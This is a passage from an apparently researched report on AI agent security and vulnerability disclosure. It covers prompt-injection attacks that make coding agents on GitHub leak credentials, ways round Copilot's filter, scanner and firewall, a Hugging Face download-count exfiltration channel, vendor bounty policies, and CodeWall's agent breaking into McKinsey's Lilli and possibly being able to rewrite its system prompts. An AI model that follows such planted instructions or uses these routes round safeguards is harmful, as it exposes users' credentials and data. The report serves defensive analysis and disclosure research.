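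The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of attacks cites 172 papers on attacks and five on defences, while a review of one type of defence cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defences. Companies also keep many of their defences private, as they do with flaws they find themselves, so the published record probably exaggerates the imbalance.

Some researchers defend favouring new attacks. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), a paper on anonymised data, argues that reviewers should accept an attack for its novelty even if the risk appears low, because it may inspire a more dangerous one later. Zhang considers a related argument, that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can defend them. That argument is more convincing for email agents, which are new, than for image recognition, where researchers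 have studied attacks for more than a decade.

Neither argument explains why so few academics go back to check whether an old attack still works. Direct figures for AI products are lacking, but evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that such work is rare. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched 13 publication venues for replications of studies on how people use security and privacy tools. They found 24 papers in ten years, none of which repeated the original study exactly. In software engineering, *From Papers to Progress* (2026) reports that replications must meet a higher standard to be accepted and may do little to help a researcher get promoted.

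The computing association USENIX runs a major security conference. Its call for papers for the 2026 conference invited studies that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", but its list of main changes for 2027 includes "No Replication submissions" (USENIX, 2026).

Security companies have a stronger reason than academics to return to a product, because they can publicize an attack that still works. Varonis got a second round of publicity when the kind of link it had used against Copilot Personal also worked on the business version. An academic who repeated the email tests and found that most vendors had fixed their agents would have a result useful to buyers, but might struggle to publish it.

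Such a retest would need fairly little preparation, because the team already has the software, the test mailboxes and a list of 63 applications. The team could send the original emails to the current version of each application to see which vendors had stopped the attack, then send reworded emails to see whether those vendors had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the original text.

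## Aonan Guan's three reports and how vendors treat outside findings

Most of the companies behind the email agents never acknowledged the university team's reports. Anthropic, Google and GitHub did respond to Aonan Guan, a security engineer who reported that a stranger could make each company's coding agent reveal credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. All three confirmed the problem and paid a bounty, but none had issued a security advisory or a CVE when Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026.

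### How text on GitHub could expose credentials

A stranger can usually report a bug on a public GitHub project by opening an issue, or propose a code change by opening a pull request. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an AI agent whenever either arrives, to sort the bug report or review the change.

The agent needs credentials for this work, including a key for paid access to a model and a token that lets it write to the project. It also reads text from strangers, runs commands and posts its results where others can see them, so it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

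Guan named the attack Comment and Control after "command and control", the security term for how attackers direct computers they have taken over. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, explains that the attacker writes the instructions and collects the stolen credentials on GitHub, so the attack needs no outside server.

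Guan first tested Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied the title of each pull request straight into Claude's prompt and set no limits on the commands Claude could run. Instructions in a title made Claude look up the credentials on the machine it was using and post them on the pull request as a "security finding". The credentials also appeared in the automated task's log, which few people read.

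Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action read the title, text and comments of each issue. The researchers wrote an issue and several comments that led the agent to publish its own key for Google's models, which anyone could then copy.

The third agent, GitHub's Copilot, was better defended. The researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a developer would see only a harmless request. The attack also required the developer to assign the issue to Copilot. GitHub had built three protections around the model, and Guan found a gap in each.

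| Protection | Gap |
|---|---|
| A filter hid credentials from the commands Copilot ran | Copies remained within reach on the same machine |
| A scanner looked for credentials before Copilot published its work | It recognised them only in their usual form |
| A firewall blocked unapproved websites | GitHub itself was an approved website |

The gap in the firewall resembles the one in EchoLeak, where data left through a trusted Microsoft service. Copilot has to send its work to GitHub, so GitHub could not remove itself from the firewall's list of allowed destinations.

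The attack does not work on every project that uses these agents, because GitHub by default withholds a project's credentials from pull requests from a stranger's copy of the project. Guan writes that some projects have changed this setting, but does not estimate how many. The default would not have prevented the attack on Gemini, which used an issue rather than a pull request.

Guan calls Comment and Control the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern against three major vendors' agents. That claim depends on a narrow reading of "pattern", because Rehberger's AgentHopper had combined attacks on several vendors' coding agents eight months earlier. Comment and Control is more distinctive in how it starts, because opening an issue or pull request could start the Anthropic and Google agents automatically, whereas a developer had to ask Rehberger's target agents to work with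 the hostile text.

### What the vendors paid and changed

| Vendor | Response to the report | Change by April 2026 | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | $100 |
| Google | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Closed the report, then reopened it | Was looking for ways to restrict access to the credentials | $500 |

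GitHub at first called the problem a known issue without significant risk, and its staff could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with part of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then reopened the report. It still called the weakness a known limitation of Copilot's design, but thanked Guan for prompting "some great internal discussions" and paid the $500.

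Anthropic's response is harder to understand. It scored the flaw at 9.3, later raised to 9.4, yet paid the smallest of the three bounties. It also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". But a tool that reviews strangers' code will inevitably read hostile text, so users have little protection when they need it most.

The repairs were also narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, though Guan had not tried to bypass the fix completely. Anthropic had blocked one command instead of allowing only the few that a code review needs. Google had left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged and relied on new instructions to the model. Similar instructions barely helped in the study of email agents,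 which gives some reason to doubt that approach.

The three bounties add up to $1,937. That would pay for about two and a half days of work by a researcher who costs $200,000 a year, the figure used in the earlier estimate for Aim. Guan also shared the credit, since Google's bounty programme names five people for the Gemini finding alone. The money can hardly have been the main reason for the research.

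### What users could not know without an advisory

All three companies paid bounties without telling users, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people on older versions did not know about the risk. The title names Microsoft because it owns GitHub.

A company can set GitHub Actions to keep using one version of a tool, which avoids unexpected changes but also means the company misses fixes until someone updates it. A scanner that checks a company's software against published CVEs and advisories would not have flagged Claude Code Security Review, although Anthropic had privately rated the flaw as critical.

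Updating would have solved only part of the problem because the fix was so narrow. Users also needed to know whether a stranger could start their agent, which credentials the agent could reach and whether they should replace any of them. Copilot's users had nothing to update, because the agent runs on GitHub's servers, but they could still check the issues they had already assigned to it for hidden text, as Guan advises.

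In their replies, the vendors explained why they did not treat the attack as an ordinary flaw, but not why they kept quiet about it. GitHub argued that the weakness is part of the design. If so, there may be no fixed version to recommend, which is a reasonable argument against issuing a CVE.

But that is a poor argument against warning users in some other way. People who cannot install a complete fix have to protect themselves, for example by removing the agent's credentials, and they can do so only if they know about the problem. Anthropic's added documentation gave some warning, but someone who had set up the tool months earlier would have had little reason to reread it.

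### The reports behind two later CVEs

In June 2026 Google and Anthropic each published a CVE for a flaw in a coding agent. Both CVEs came from research by outsiders other than Guan. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee Security, presented that research in August at Black Hat, a large security conference.

Google's flaw was in Gemini CLI, which the agent in Guan's attack also used. Google published its advisory on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces it. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the settings in any project it opened, so a stranger could submit a project with settings that ran the stranger's program. In one mode, Gemini CLI also ignored the user's list of permitted commands. The advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

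SecurityWeek notes that Meged's attack used no prompt injection and did not depend on any decision by the model, so it was different from Guan's. An endpoint scanner could have sent Gemini any number of test prompts without finding the flaw.

The official CVE record, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), appeared on 24 June as CVE-2026-12537. A security team that tracked flaws only by CVE would have learned of this one two months after Google's advisory. Both documents list Meged as a finder, but the advisory adds Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, while the CVE record adds Devansh Batham. The flaw would count as an outside discovery in a study like Mosk's either way.

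CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, was another way to get data out of the tool. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. Anyone can publish files there, and the site counts their downloads. An attacker who had slipped instructions into Claude's work could receive data through those counts.

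Suppose Claude has access to a four-digit code. The attacker publishes 40 files, one for each possible digit in each position, and hidden instructions make Claude download the four files that match the code. The attacker then reads the code from the four download counts that have risen, without Claude ever contacting a server the attacker owns.

Anthropic had approved something in advance and missed a way to send data through it, as it had with the commands that Rehberger used to leak data through DNS. Anthropic fixed the Hugging Face flaw in version 2.1.163 and thanked Novee in its advisory. GitLab lists a medium severity score of 6.5, while OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives 6.0, also medium, under a newer version of the scoring system.

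Anthropic therefore published a CVE for a medium-severity flaw but not for the one it had rated critical. It was probably making the same distinction as in its replies to Rehberger, since the Hugging Face flaw broke Claude Code's rule about asking permission, while the attack on the review tool did not break any promise. A customer who uses CVEs to judge risk would wrongly rank the medium flaw above the critical one.

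Meged's research also suggests that vendors sometimes repair one route at a time, as Microsoft seems to have done with Copilot. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three successive attacks on Claude Code's GitHub Action:

1. Anthropic checked each command in 23 ways, but Meged found an option that passed the checks and then ran a program.
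2. Anthropic removed Claude's access to general commands, and Meged extracted credentials through commands for reading files, which Claude could use without approval.
3. Anthropic closed that route too, and Meged used the download counts on Hugging Face.

Meged attacked the vendors' own projects with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer for setting up the agent badly. The research also covered OpenAI's agent, Codex, which did some automated work in two stages. An attacker could leave instructions during the first stage that the second stage, which had more permissions, would trust. OpenAI separated the stages, and Google redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. Witts reports that the vendors had patched all the flaws by August.

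GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code's GitHub Action checked in one mode whether a person had started it, but not in another, so an attacker could start it with hostile text. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that the same product could expose credentials when it processed untrusted content. Including Guan, who reported on the related review tool, at least four outside researchers or teams had found ways to attack Anthropic's agents on GitHub.

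### The disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors

Anthropic, Google and GitHub had channels for receiving outside reports, but many AI vendors do not. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They took the vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a technology analysis company, and searched security files, bounty platforms and the vendors' websites for policies.

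They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), not even an email address for security reports. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that make their own models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Among vendors of data science platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, though some of their products may be harder for outsiders to reach.

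Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups, which they called proactive, silent and restrictive, and divided the proactive group further.

| Group | Vendors | How they treat AI reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive: active supporters | 9 | Invite reports and explain how they judge them | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | Add AI products or flaws to their existing lists | Amazon, Apple, NVIDIA |
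| Proactive: back channel | 8 | Offer a separate, unpaid route | GitHub, OpenAI, Cohere |
| Silent | 115 | Take security reports but do not mention AI | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor |

The label "restrictive" is misleading for most of the vendors it covers. A start-up that has never published an address for security reports may not have thought about it, whereas Tripadvisor chose to exclude attacks on its AI. Nubank, one of the seven vendors that refuse AI reports, describes its exclusion as temporary.

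A vendor can also handle AI flaws reasonably without mentioning AI in its policy. Cursor's policy does not mention it, but the company has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run programs through prompt injection and has published an advisory about it. Anthropic and Google are in the most supportive group but published nothing about Guan's findings. GitHub's separate route for AI problems offers no payment, but GitHub did pay Guan, who had reported through its ordinary bounty programme. A researcher can therefore learn from a policy where to send a report, but a buyer can learn little from it about what the vendor will do with that report.

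The researchers also recorded which problems the policies included or excluded. The table shows some of their counts.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident but false answers) | 1 | 6 |

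About 95% of the vendors in the study had not told researchers whether they would accept reports of prompt injection. Only 14 policies addressed this. Some of the other vendors would probably accept a prompt injection that exposed private data, treating it as an ordinary data leak. A researcher with a finding like Guan's would therefore do better to begin the report with the stolen credentials than with the hidden text.

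Vendors revised their policies much more often after ChatGPT appeared. Seven updated their rules on AI in 2023, at least twenty did in 2024, and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025. The study's earliest dates may be unreliable, since it reports that the software company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before Willison named the technique. Either the date is wrong or the term meant something else.

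The study covers only public policies, up to August 2025. It could not observe private bounty programmes or the vendors' own testing.

### Why vendors exclude some reports

Vendors most often excluded AI problems for having no clear effect on security, a reason eight of them gave. Seven regarded some problems as expected behaviour of the model. Five wanted attacks that worked reliably, four considered the risk low, and two argued that they could not directly fix the problem.

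The first of these reasons makes sense for many jailbreaks. Google explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an insult has not gained access to anyone else's data, and the company's security staff would have nothing obvious to fix.

Requiring an attack to work every time is less reasonable. Language models can respond differently to the same text, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again, as the tests of email agents showed. A vendor could instead ask for a success rate over a fixed number of attempts, the kind of figure Rehberger reported for Claude Code's auto mode.

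OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A company may need to retrain a model to reduce such behaviour, and retraining may not eliminate it. This is a fair reason to exclude reports of these issues from a programme that pays for each repairable flaw. But the model's developers still need to learn about the problem, so the vendor should provide another way to report it.

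Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 publicly known incidents that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation in model output accounted for 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quiet data leak.

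Rewards for AI flaws were usually at least as high as those for other flaws. Of 33 programmes that published prices, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more for most AI flaws and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw. Guan's $100 is therefore not typical of the advertised prices, although published maximums are a poor guide to what most researchers receive.

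### Rules at the four largest programmes

The rules at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI differ mainly in where they draw the line between security flaws and other bad behaviour by a model. Anthropic takes security reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, allows anonymous reports and invites reports on model safety. It has also extended its bounties to the safeguards meant to prevent jailbreaks.

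Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its AI bounty programme. It sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. It revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to change how it judges reports and what it pays for them.

OpenAI has used the Bugcrowd platform for reports of security flaws and a separate form for harmful content, but has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that offer bounties for AI safety problems.

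These differences matter when one attack affects several companies. Guan's team used one idea against three products, but had to satisfy three sets of staff with different rules. Anthropic called its flaw critical, while GitHub initially saw no significant risk in a very similar one. The products had different protections, so neither judgement was absurd, but together they would have done little to help a customer decide which agent was safer.

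### Safe harbour and a shared reporting form

A researcher who tests a hosted AI product often uses the vendor's servers, possibly in ways the vendor's terms forbid. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the testing rules. This protection would have mattered more to Meged, who attacked the vendors' own projects, than to someone working only on their own test projects.

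Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that didn't. These figures imply that about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offered one. Someone who finds a flaw in a product from one of the other vendors may have to choose between reporting it at some legal risk and saying nothing. Vendors give up little by publicly promising a safe harbour, since they can still act against anyone who breaks the rules.

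In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers called for vendors to offer safe harbours and share a standard way of reporting AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put the reporting proposal into practice. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems, run by vendors, public agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

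They identified five difficulties. Researchers often do not know which channels exist, the channels disagree about what to accept, and forms ask for very different information. Recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected companies, and few systems warn researchers that some evidence, such as abusive images of children, is illegal to possess.

OpenAI's security form had seven fields, for example, while the form for MITRE's database of attacks on AI had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Few collected details such as the model version and product the researcher had used, although the vendors told Longpre and colleagues that they needed this information. An attack on Claude may work in a coding agent but fail on Anthropic's website.

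FLARE-AI is a free online form that tries to solve these problems. It first asks whether the reported issue has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory, so a person in a hurry can send a short report, while a security researcher can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a machine-readable report and, if the researcher agrees, sends it to several vendors and coordinators at once.

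FLARE-AI would have saved Guan some paperwork and could have alerted the makers of coding agents that the researchers had not tested. It would not have forced Anthropic, Google or GitHub to publish an advisory, and it could not make an unresponsive vendor answer, a problem Rehberger had met with Devin. Sending details to many companies also increases the chance that someone will leak an unfixed flaw, though FLARE-AI lets the researcher choose the recipients and does not store reports.

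So far the evidence for FLARE-AI comes from its development. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team used their feedback to change confusing terms and add missing options. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Vendors may also prefer their own forms, because a report that goes to several competitors gives each less control over when the flaw becomes public.

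### AI-written reports and the bounty programmes in 2026

By 2026 the vendors' larger problem was often the number of reports they received. Researchers could use AI to find and describe flaws, but the same tools could also produce convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how inaccurate and invented reports overwhelmed bounty programmes and led some companies to suspend theirs.

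A false report can take seconds to generate and an hour to disprove. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and needs an hour to check each one. It spends an average of five hours for each real flaw it finds. If AI then adds 300 reports, of which ten are valid, the vendor finds 30 flaws instead of 20, but the average rises to more than 13 hours. It may have to hire more staff, check less carefully or accept fewer reports.

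Many of the AI-assisted reports were valid, though. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, both records, compared with about $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. More people were finding flaws that Microsoft considered worth paying for, but total payments grew more slowly than the number of researchers, so the average fell from about $49,000 to $36,000 each.

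In the week Microsoft's figures came out, Apple limited how many flaws one researcher could report and Google changed its prices. A limit makes it harder to flood a programme with invented flaws, but it also restricts researchers who find many real ones. A strict limit at each vendor might have forced Rehberger to hold back some of his findings or publish them without waiting for a fix.

Some vendors had tried a milder rule earlier. Two of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied addressed researchers' use of AI, and at least one required researchers to disclose when they had used it to write a report. Disclosure by itself does little to help the person checking the report, because knowing that AI wrote it doesn't establish whether the flaw is real.

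A report is more useful when the vendor can check its evidence quickly. GitHub's staff could not reproduce Guan's attack and closed the report, and they changed their minds only after Guan argued the case again. Staff with hundreds of other reports to read might not have looked again. To show that an attack can steal credentials, a researcher could supply a test project containing a made-up key and instructions for repeating the attack. The vendor could run the test automatically and pass the report to a person only if the key appeared where a stranger could read it.

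## CodeWall's AI agent and McKinsey's chatbot

On 28 February 2026 an AI agent built by CodeWall, a London start-up, broke into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. More than 43,000 employees could use Lilli to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss work for clients. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. The case is another example of a very small outsider finding serious flaws, although Price says the agent did the searching.

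### How the agent got in

Price describes the attack in CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent started with a domain name and no password. It mapped McKinsey's internet-facing systems and found publicly accessible documentation for Lilli's programming interface. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, addresses that each accept one kind of request from other software. Most required a login, but 22 did not.

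One of the 22 wrote users' searches to Lilli's database and was open to SQL injection, the older attack that Willison named prompt injection after. The standard defence is to pass data separately from the command, but McKinsey's programmers had done this for only part of what a user could send.

If a consultant searches for "airline pricing", the browser sends Lilli a field with a name, such as "query", and a value, "airline pricing". Lilli passed the value to the database separately from the command, so the database would have treated a hostile value as plain text. But Lilli copied the field's name straight into the command. The names normally come from the company's own web page and never change, so a programmer can easily forget that an attacker can write a request by hand and use any text as the name.

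The standard remedy is to send values to the database as separate data, but this does not protect the names of tables and columns, as D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. Programmers can instead check each name against a fixed list. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names word for word, a sign that the names had become part of the command. It could not see the command, so it made about fifteen attempts to work out its structure, learning more from each error message, until the database returned real data. The agent also found that Lilli would show one employee's records to someone else without checking whether that person was allowed to see them. By combining the two flaws, it could read individual employees' search histories.

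Price told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in fees for the AI model. That is far less than the $500 Rehberger paid to test Devin, but the $20 excludes the cost of building the agent and of any failed attacks on other companies. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the attack plausible but doubts that CodeWall has published enough detail to support the two-hour figure. Extracting data through this kind of injection is usually slow, though detailed error messages may have made it faster.

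### Why scanners missed the flaw

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and the outside testers it hired had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall tried ZAP, a popular free scanner for web applications, which did not find it either.

McKinsey's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) says that the firm regularly scans its servers and pays another company for penetration tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. It does not list the systems covered by those tests. The flaw may also have come from an update made after McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023.

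A web scanner sends many known attacks to an application and looks for revealing responses. According to Kiledjian, most tools place these attacks in field values, and few testers think to try the field names. A scanner that tried both would need to send many more requests, and the extra ones would usually reveal nothing because many applications ignore field names they don't recognise.

The missing logins were easier to find. A scanner can detect that an endpoint responds without a login, but it can't tell whether the owner intended this, because some endpoints, such as the one that logs people in, have to be open. Someone at McKinsey could have gone through the list of 200 and asked whether each open one was meant to be open. Lilli's programmers apparently did not follow the firm's own rules, which deny all access that nobody has explicitly permitted and require a second proof of identity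 for applications with confidential data.

An endpoint scanner such as garak would not have helped, because the agent got into the database without sending Lilli's model any hostile prompts.

### What the agent reached and what it read

CodeWall's post gives very large figures for the data within the agent's reach. The table sets some of them beside what remains uncertain.

| CodeWall's figure | What remains uncertain |
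|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages, unencrypted | How many the agent read |
| 728,000 files | Whether an attacker could have opened them. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent could list the names, but that the files were elsewhere and "never at risk" |
| 57,000 user accounts | Why there were more accounts than employees. Some may have belonged to former staff |
| 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research | How many the agent read |
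| 95 sets of model settings, including system prompts | Whether the agent could have changed them all. CodeWall does not report changing any |

Kiledjian separates data the agent could have reached, data it read and data it copied out. Most of Price's figures seem to belong to the first category. A query can count the 46.5 million rows in a table without displaying any of them, so even a precise total doesn't show that anyone read the messages.

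The agent read some real data. Price quotes its reaction to the first real employee identifier ("WOW!"), and the agent also reached people's search histories. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence that an outsider could check. Price writes that the agent accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and judge its impact.

The best evidence for the break-in comes from McKinsey, which confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. McKinsey also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without permission had accessed confidential client information. This does not contradict Price's figures, which mostly describe what someone could have accessed. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so it leaves open whether the agent read employees' messages or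 McKinsey's own research. Outsiders cannot check the logs the investigation relied on.

Some later accounts dropped these distinctions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "728,000 confidential files" among the things the agent gained access to. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes 95 system prompts that an attacker could have rewritten, but Price's figure of 95 includes model configurations as well as prompts.

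### Rewriting Lilli's instructions

Lilli's system prompts, its standing instructions, controlled how it answered questions, which requests it refused and how it cited sources. McKinsey kept them in the database the agent had entered, and Price writes that an attacker could have changed them with a single command.

He is probably right that the agent could write to part of the database, because the vulnerable endpoint was built to save searches there. Whether the agent could also change the prompts depends on the permissions McKinsey had given that endpoint. CodeWall says the agent could write to the entire database but has published no proof.

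Suppose an attacker added a sentence to Lilli's system prompt instructing it to play down a particular company's debts. Consultants advising a client on whether to buy that company would receive misleading summaries from a tool they trusted, and Lilli would otherwise seem to work normally. An attacker could also mislead them by altering documents, but would have to find and change every document that mentioned the debts. One sentence in the system prompt could affect the answers given to everyone at the firm. Price adds that an attacker could make Lilli put confidential information in its answers, which a consultant might then copy into a document for a client.

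Malicious instructions in the system prompt would have been harder for the model to resist than an indirect prompt injection such as EchoLeak, because the system prompt is the one place where the model is supposed to find the developer's instructions. Training the model to ignore commands hidden in data, as Google did with Gemini, would therefore not have protected against this.

Price claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since a company may record every change to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts. McKinsey could, for example, have compared the live prompts with an approved copy every hour. It could also have blocked the search feature from changing the prompts, a precaution that takes little effort and would have prevented this harm even if the injection had worked.

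### Conventional flaws and flaws that work through the model

Only some flaws in AI products depend on the model. If Lilli had used an ordinary search box instead of a model, its database would have been just as exposed, so its flaw was a conventional one. EchoLeak would not have worked against a search box, because a search box would not have followed the instructions in the email.

Many attacks use both kinds of flaw. EchoLeak, for example, also relied on Microsoft's failure to remove one type of link. But Meged's attack on Gemini CLI was entirely conventional.

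The distinction matters most when a company has to fix the product. McKinsey closed the open endpoints and blocked public access to the documentation the day after CodeWall's first email, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. McKinsey's job was easier partly because it was changing a tool for its own staff. It was also easier because a missing login and an unchecked field name can be fixed completely, while prompt injection has no known complete fix.

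D'Angelo argues that much of what people call AI security is still ordinary software and data security. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security firm SRLabs, reached a similar view after the news about Lilli prompted them to test a company's AI assistant. They write that the worst flaws in such assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection, because companies set up new services in days or weeks and neglect the systems around the model. They add that they didn't need an AI agent to find flaws like these. Maugeri counted AI-related CVEs and found that two thirds were conventional, which is consistent with D'Angelo's argument.

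Wharton's analysis focuses more on what is new, describing prompts and the documents a model retrieves as vulnerable in ways that traditional code never was. That is a fair description of the damage an attacker could have done to Lilli, but not of how the agent got in. A buyer who commissioned only a test of the model would have missed the flaw, while a conventional test alone might not have covered who could edit the prompts.

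The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent could find something like EchoLeak, but better evidence that an agent can do the work of a patient web tester very cheaply. The work involved reading the documentation for 200 endpoints, trying the open ones and recognising what an odd error message meant. An experienced person could have done all of this, but would have charged much more than $20.

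CodeWall's later attacks suggest that its success against McKinsey was not just luck. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes how the agent found an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a rival of McKinsey, that ran database commands without requiring a login. CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026) reports that at Bain, a third consulting firm, the agent found login details in a public file in under 18 minutes and then used another SQL injection.

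These flaws were also conventional, and the one at BCG was simpler than the one in Lilli. In another case, the agent combined four minor bugs to take over an organisation's account at a company that makes an AI recruiter, so it can chain flaws together, at least conventional ones. CodeWall has not published how many other companies the agent attacked without finding anything serious.

CodeWall sells the agent, so it also had a commercial reason to present it as highly capable. Price's post about Lilli ends by inviting companies to try the agent, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the attack as a calling card. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reports that the company formally launched in October 2026 with $4 million in new funding.

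### Who chose McKinsey, and whether it had agreed

Price writes that the agent suggested McKinsey because the firm had a public disclosure policy and had recently updated Lilli. He told The Stack in more detail that he had asked a model for well-known organisations that had such policies and met a few other conditions. The model therefore found McKinsey using criteria he had set. In the BCG case, CodeWall writes that it agreed to the agent's suggestion before starting the attack.

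Kiledjian objects to CodeWall presenting this as an attractive feature, because it raises questions about who controls the agent and who is liable for its choices. Those questions seem fairly simple to answer here, since whoever runs the agent can read the target's name and disclosure policy before letting it begin.

Whether such a test is legal can depend on permission. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly uses an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems without authorisation commits a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The firm considers the question more complex when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. CodeWall, however, deliberately sent its agent to attack McKinsey, so the legality of the attack depended on whether McKinsey had agreed to such tests.

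Price argues that McKinsey's policy amounted to explicit authorisation and that CodeWall followed it. Digital Health Insights also treats the attack as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme, which invites researchers to test "designated" systems. But Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli's live database was among them. CodeWall requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw, after the agent had already gained access.

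McKinsey does not seem to have objected. According to Price, its staff corrected a draft of his post and agreed on the publication date, 9 March. Kiledjian thinks nine days was too short for a full investigation, including a check on whether anyone else had used the flaw. Still, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints a week earlier, so the post gave attackers little they could use against Lilli.

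Other researchers can't count on such a friendly response. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* exclude other companies' data from their safe harbour, and the BCG data warehouse that CodeWall's agent entered contained data licensed from other companies. A researcher may not know whose data a system holds until they have looked at some of it.

An agent working alone may see a lot before a person can intervene. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent automatically stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems at McKinsey. By then, according to CodeWall's timeline, it had documented 27 findings. A company that wants such tests could publish a list of the systems an agent may enter and require the agent to stop and notify a person as soon as it sees a real record.

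## Project Glasswing and the market for outside research

CodeWall's agent gave an outsider a cheap way to search for flaws. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the agent broke into Lilli, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including some of the largest vendors, early access to a much stronger tool. The tool, Claude Mythos Preview, is a model that can find software flaws and write working attacks with little human help. Most outsiders could not use it, and independent researchers who earn bounties had to go on using public models. If vendors could now find most of the flaws themselves, those researchers might earn less and stop looking.

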